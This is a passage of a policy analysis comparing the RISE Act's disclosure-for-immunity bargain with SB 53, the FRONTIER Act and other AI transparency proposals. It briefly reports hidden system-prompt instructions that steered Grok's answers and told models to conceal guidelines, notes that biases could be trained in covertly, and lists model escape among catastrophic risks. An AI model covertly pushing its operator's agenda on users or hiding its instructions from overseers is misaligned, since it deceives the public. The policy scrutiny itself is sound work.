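Kokotajlo also objects that a 30-day gap between release and disclosure could be too long in a crisis. This problem applies only to new versions, because section 4(a)(1) requires publication before a product is first deployed. The bill doesn't distinguish a new version from a new product, so a company might replace its tool's underlying model with a far more capable one, call the result version 2, and publish the new model card four weeks later. If it released a new version every month, professionals might always be reading the previous version's model card.

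Smaller changes might not trigger the 30-day deadline. A developer can edit a system prompt in minutes, and a few lines can greatly change a product's behavior, as happened with xAI's Grok in May 2025. If a court didn't count such an edit as a new version, the deadline would apply only if the developer later discovered a material failure mode.

Kokotajlo's objection is strongest for dangerous failures in products already in use. The bill sets the same deadline for a material flaw that wastes a lawyer's time as for one that could kill a patient. A developer may reasonably need several weeks to find the cause of an error and test a fix, but it needs much less time to tell doctors to double-check doses of a particular drug. The bill gives it only one reason to warn them before the deadline, which is the risk that a court will find the delay reckless.

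The deadline also starts running only when the developer "discovers" the problem. One engineer's suspicion after reading a complaint might count as discovery, or the company might argue that it discovered nothing until a formal investigation had finished. A developer that rarely investigates complaints could delay the deadline for a long time.

### Lawsuits as the only check

The bill names no regulator to collect the documents, examine the redactions, track the deadlines or impose fines. A doctor who suspected that a developer had redacted too much of a specification could complain to the developer or stop using the product, but the bill gives nobody a right to sue for the missing text. Under California's training data law, by contrast, the state could take a developer to court over an inadequate summary before anyone had suffered harm.

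Under the RISE Act, compliance would become an issue only after an injured person had sued and the developer had claimed immunity. The bill doesn't assign the burden of proof, but a defendant usually has to prove that it qualifies for this kind of protection, so the developer would probably have to show that it had published the right documents before deployment. The injured person might then have to prove that a late update caused the harm, since section 4(c) works as an exception to the immunity.

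The developer's internal messages and bug reports might show when it discovered a failure mode. A judge could read a redacted passage in private, or let the plaintiff's lawyers see it under a confidentiality order. The parties would need a dated copy of the model card to establish what it contained on the day of an injury, but the bill doesn't require developers to keep one. If a judge upheld the immunity before the two sides had exchanged evidence, the plaintiff might never see any of this material.

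Courts could take years to decide what the conditions mean. OpenEvidence's lawsuits against Pathway and Doximity lasted about 20 months in all, and the settlement came as OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over key communications. A developer worried about losing on its redactions could also settle, and other developers would still not know what they may withhold.

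## How the conditions compare with proposals from AI safety advocates

The AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed the RISE Act, but its own case for publishing AI instructions has little to do with malpractice. The group fears that a company could use hidden instructions in a popular AI product to steer public opinion or eventually gain political power. Many other safety advocates worry more about disasters that could kill dozens of people or more. Under the RISE Act, companies could still choose to keep their instructions hidden, and none of the Act's conditions deals specifically with disasters.

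### The argument for public prompts and specifications

The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* starts with the Grok incident of May 2025. According to Grok's output, someone had added an instruction to its system prompt to treat "white genocide" in South Africa as real and to reflect this in every answer. The group warns that Grok may have hallucinated this text, but it cites two other cases of hidden instructions. An earlier Grok prompt told the model not to mention Elon Musk's role in spreading misinformation. In 2024, Google's image generator drew Black and brown Nazi soldiers because a hidden instruction asked for a mix of genders and ethnicities. That instruction also told the model not to reveal the guidelines.

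The system prompt is the easiest place to tamper with a model, because a few added lines affect every conversation. The group argues that a company can't tamper with a public prompt without everyone knowing.

A patient manipulator would train the bias into the model instead. A company typically writes a specification of the values it wants, which people and AI systems turn into thousands of example questions and answers. The company then trains the model on good and bad answers for weeks or months to teach it to follow the specification. A bias introduced this way could be much subtler than Grok's, and it would not appear in the prompt. The group therefore wants companies to publish the specification too, and suggests that governments consider requiring them to publish both the prompt and the specification. It thinks publishing the whole training process is impractical.

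The RISE Act's definition of a model specification covers more than the AI Futures Project asks developers to publish. It also includes rater guidance and any hidden text the product receives besides the system prompt. The hidden text could matter in a case like Grok's. Some people suggested that the South Africa instruction had reached the model through a connected tool, and the AI Futures Project concedes that, if so, publishing the system prompt would not have exposed it. The bill's definition would cover the tool's text.

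The group's long-term concern is who would control AI systems far more capable than people. A specification might require such a system to obey the company's chief executive even when that means breaking its usual ethical rules, or to follow company leadership only through normal procedures and never when an order is illegal. If the specification is public, outsiders can object before the system is powerful enough for the difference to matter.

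A company could publish one specification and train its model on another. The AI Futures Project argues that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that whistleblower laws, such as one proposed by Senator Chuck Grassley, would make such lies riskier. An employee who knew of a secret specification could report it and collect a reward, and the company could face at least securities fraud charges. This argument seems plausible for a specification that a whole training team has to use, but it is weaker for a prompt that two or three people can edit.

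The RISE Act has no whistleblower provision. A developer that published a false specification would not have met the bill's conditions, and people could still sue it under state law for knowing misrepresentation, but someone would first have to discover that the specification was false.

The AI Futures Project also accepts that some text is too dangerous to publish. For example, a specification might list the most effective bomb-making techniques to specify what the model should avoid. The group would let the company redact that list if it explained why and gave the public a reason to trust the redaction, such as a statement from outside experts who had read the passage. The RISE Act's narrower redaction rule would not let a developer withhold the list.

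### Whether companies should be able to opt out

Kokotajlo's broadest objection is that the bill is optional. VentureBeat reports that he worries a company can accept liability and keep its specifications secret, which would limit how much transparency the bill adds in the riskiest cases.

The companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to opt out. Publishing a specification does a developer little harm if the contents are dull, as the AI Futures Project says OpenAI's and Anthropic's mostly are. But if a developer had told its model to favor the owner's politics, publishing that instruction would cause a scandal. The developer could avoid this by giving up the bill's immunity, which covers only professional use and is worth very little for a chatbot that people mostly use for news and conversation. The bill would therefore have given xAI almost no reason to publish the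 prompt behind the Grok incident.

Customers might not push developers to opt in, either. A hospital that buys a qualifying product gets better documents but probably loses the chance to recover money from the developer after an error, so its lawyers might prefer a product whose developer had not opted in.

Kokotajlo has also said that the public deserves to know what goals and values companies try to give their AI systems, and that the bill does not require companies to disclose them. He is right that disclosure is not compulsory, but a company that wants the immunity must publish its model specification. The bill's definition of that term expressly covers text that sets a product's intended "goals," along with any constitution used in training, which is largely a statement of values. The conditions would still miss goals that nobody writes down. For example, a company could instill a political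 leaning through its choice of training examples without mentioning it in any document the bill covers.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose whether to publish in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Professionals get the documents unless a developer refuses to publish, in which case it remains fully exposed to lawsuits and an injured client's lawyers can demand its prompts and internal records as evidence. An optional scheme is also harder to challenge in court than a mandate like California's training data law, and it needs no new agency. It can also apply to small developers that mandatory proposals often exempt because of their size, such as a ten-person company that makes a radiology tool.

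The bill gives developers the most reason to publish when the harm could lead to a lawsuit. A patient who receives the wrong dose has a claim, and the developer can publish to gain protection from it. If a chatbot nudged millions of people toward one candidate, they would struggle to show that any of them had suffered an injury a court could compensate. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore stronger against the bill as a safeguard for the public than as an exchange of transparency for protection from malpractice suits.

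### Model cards without audits

Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, argued that publishing model cards without strong outside audits and risk assessments may give people a false sense of security.

Under the RISE Act, the developer would choose the tests, run them and write up the results. Suppose the maker of a legal research tool reports that 2% of its citations are wrong. That figure might come from tests on well-known federal cases, and a lawyer handling a local zoning dispute might see far more errors. The bill's peer standard would expose this difference only if competitors also tested obscure cases. A precise number might make the lawyer less careful than a vague warning would.

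Most of the audits that safety advocates propose examine how a company manages catastrophic risks, so a clean result would not help a lawyer judge how well a model handles zoning cases. To answer Bullock's objection in professional work, the bill would need to require independent tests of accuracy on professional tasks, perhaps by specialists in each field. Those tests would cost more than a model card, and small companies might decide that the immunity wasn't worth the expense.

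### Four other designs

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued for AI transparency with Kokotajlo in a 2024 TIME article. Ball's (2025) model law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is his own proposal, not a safety group's bill. In its findings, Ball favors lawsuits over detailed regulation for governing AI, so the law would require publication but leave developers liable.

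California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state.

In March 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to write disclosure rules for widely used or high-risk models. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a federal system of safety reports and audits. The table uses the July 22, 2026, version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised.

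Several of the thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its scale.

| | RISE Act | Ball's draft | SB 53 | Foundation Model Transparency Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status of the duty** | Optional, in return for immunity | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| **Who is covered** | Any developer whose product professionals use for clients | For the specification: makers of language models for children, and developers with 25 million monthly US users whose products minors may use. For the safety framework: developers spending $1 billion on frontier research in three years | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models that pose significant risks, exceed 10 million monthly users or downloads, or exceed 10²⁶ operations.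 Fully open-source models are exempt | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies above set levels of revenue and AI spending |
| **What they publish** | Model card and model specification, including the system prompt. Guidance goes to professionals | Behavior specification and safety framework | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of training data, limitations, test results and computing power, among other things | Safety framework, a report on each new model and an audit report |
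| **Grounds for redaction** | Trade secrets unrelated to safety, in the specification only | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | The same, plus compliance with law | Security, public safety, national security, compliance with federal law | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law |
| **Updates** | Within 30 days of a new version or a serious new failure mode | Specification: yearly, and before material changes | Model report: by release. Framework changes: within 30 days | Left to the FTC's rules | Model report: by release. Reasons for framework changes: within 30 days |
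| **Outside checking** | None | Not required, but the framework must explain when the company uses outside evaluators | Not required, but large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Not required | Yearly audits, plus reviews by licensed organizations at least every six months for the largest developers |
| **Enforcement** | Loss of immunity if someone sues | FTC | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | FTC | Federal and participating state attorneys general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day |

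Only the RISE Act names the system prompt. Ball comes closest to the AI Futures Project's other request, because his draft would require a behavior specification for the largest consumer products. The specification would have to list the rules that users can't override and explain whose instructions take priority when the company, its business customers and users disagree. But a company could write this document without publishing the prompt. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's July text don't require a behavior specification, so xAI could have complied with either while keeping Grok's prompt secret.

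Two of the designs would solve practical problems that the RISE Act does not. Ball would require a public archive of every earlier version of the specification, with a log of the changes and the reasons for them. If the RISE Act had the same rule, an injured client could easily prove what the specification contained on the day of an error.

The Foundation Model Transparency Act would require a covered company that builds on another company's covered model to link to that model's disclosures, if they comply with the rules, and report any significant changes it made. The maker of a legal research tool would then know which documents it had to write.

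The same bill may be the most useful of the four to professionals. It requires test results and information about the precautions built into a model for medical questions, financial decisions and other sensitive subjects. It doesn't list trade secrets as a ground for redaction, but most of what it requires is summary information that a company could probably provide without revealing trade secrets.

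Ball's draft also shows that a bargain with industry can be mandatory. For three years, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over disclosure, discrimination, pricing and mental health, to the extent that the duties regulate how developers build or release models. Covered developers would have to publish whether or not they wanted that relief. A company with something to hide could opt out under the RISE Act, but not under Ball's draft. The drawback is that state disclosure laws, possibly including parts of SB 53, would be suspended.

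### Professional errors and catastrophic risks

The RISE Act and most safety proposals address very different harms. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's July text define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Ball's draft sets the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. An AI dosing error that killed one patient would fall far below these thresholds, and even one that killed hundreds might not count, because it isn't one of the listed kinds of incident.

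The RISE Act's immunity would not affect a developer's liability when someone uses its model to design a pathogen, because that person is not a doctor or other professional serving a client. The model card that a developer must publish to qualify for immunity might still reveal something about this danger, since it has to cover risk mitigations. But the bill defines a product's risks mainly in terms of errors, and accurate instructions for making a weapon do not clearly count as an error.

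SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a safety report by the day of deployment, even for a new version of an existing model, because a report that appears a month later could be too late to prevent a disaster. Both also cover models that are not on sale. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers send the government regular summaries of the risks from models that they use internally. If a company kept such a model for its own research, no professional would see it or need a model card for it.

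The FRONTIER Act leaves out small companies by design. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Leaving them out makes sense for catastrophic risks, which probably depend on how capable a model is, but it would make less sense for professional errors, because a small company's clinical tool can injure a patient as easily as Google's can.

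### What safety groups have supported

Safety groups have been more willing to accept disclosure as a first step than as a complete policy. Two of these groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, cosponsored SB 53, which requires disclosure but not audits.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, and it won wider support as it was strengthened. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases called the later, stronger bill the best AI safety proposal so far. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had criticized the draft, also backed the bill, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases. ARI considered the bill an improvement but objected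 that it would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

By September many of these groups were asking for more than disclosure. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and others argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set the standards and independent auditors to examine the models, whether or not the companies agreed, and they asked Congress to let states go further. The RISE Act includes none of these measures.

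The newest bills in Congress are closer to the letter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Beyer, Jacobs and Representative Celeste Maloy. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

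Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.
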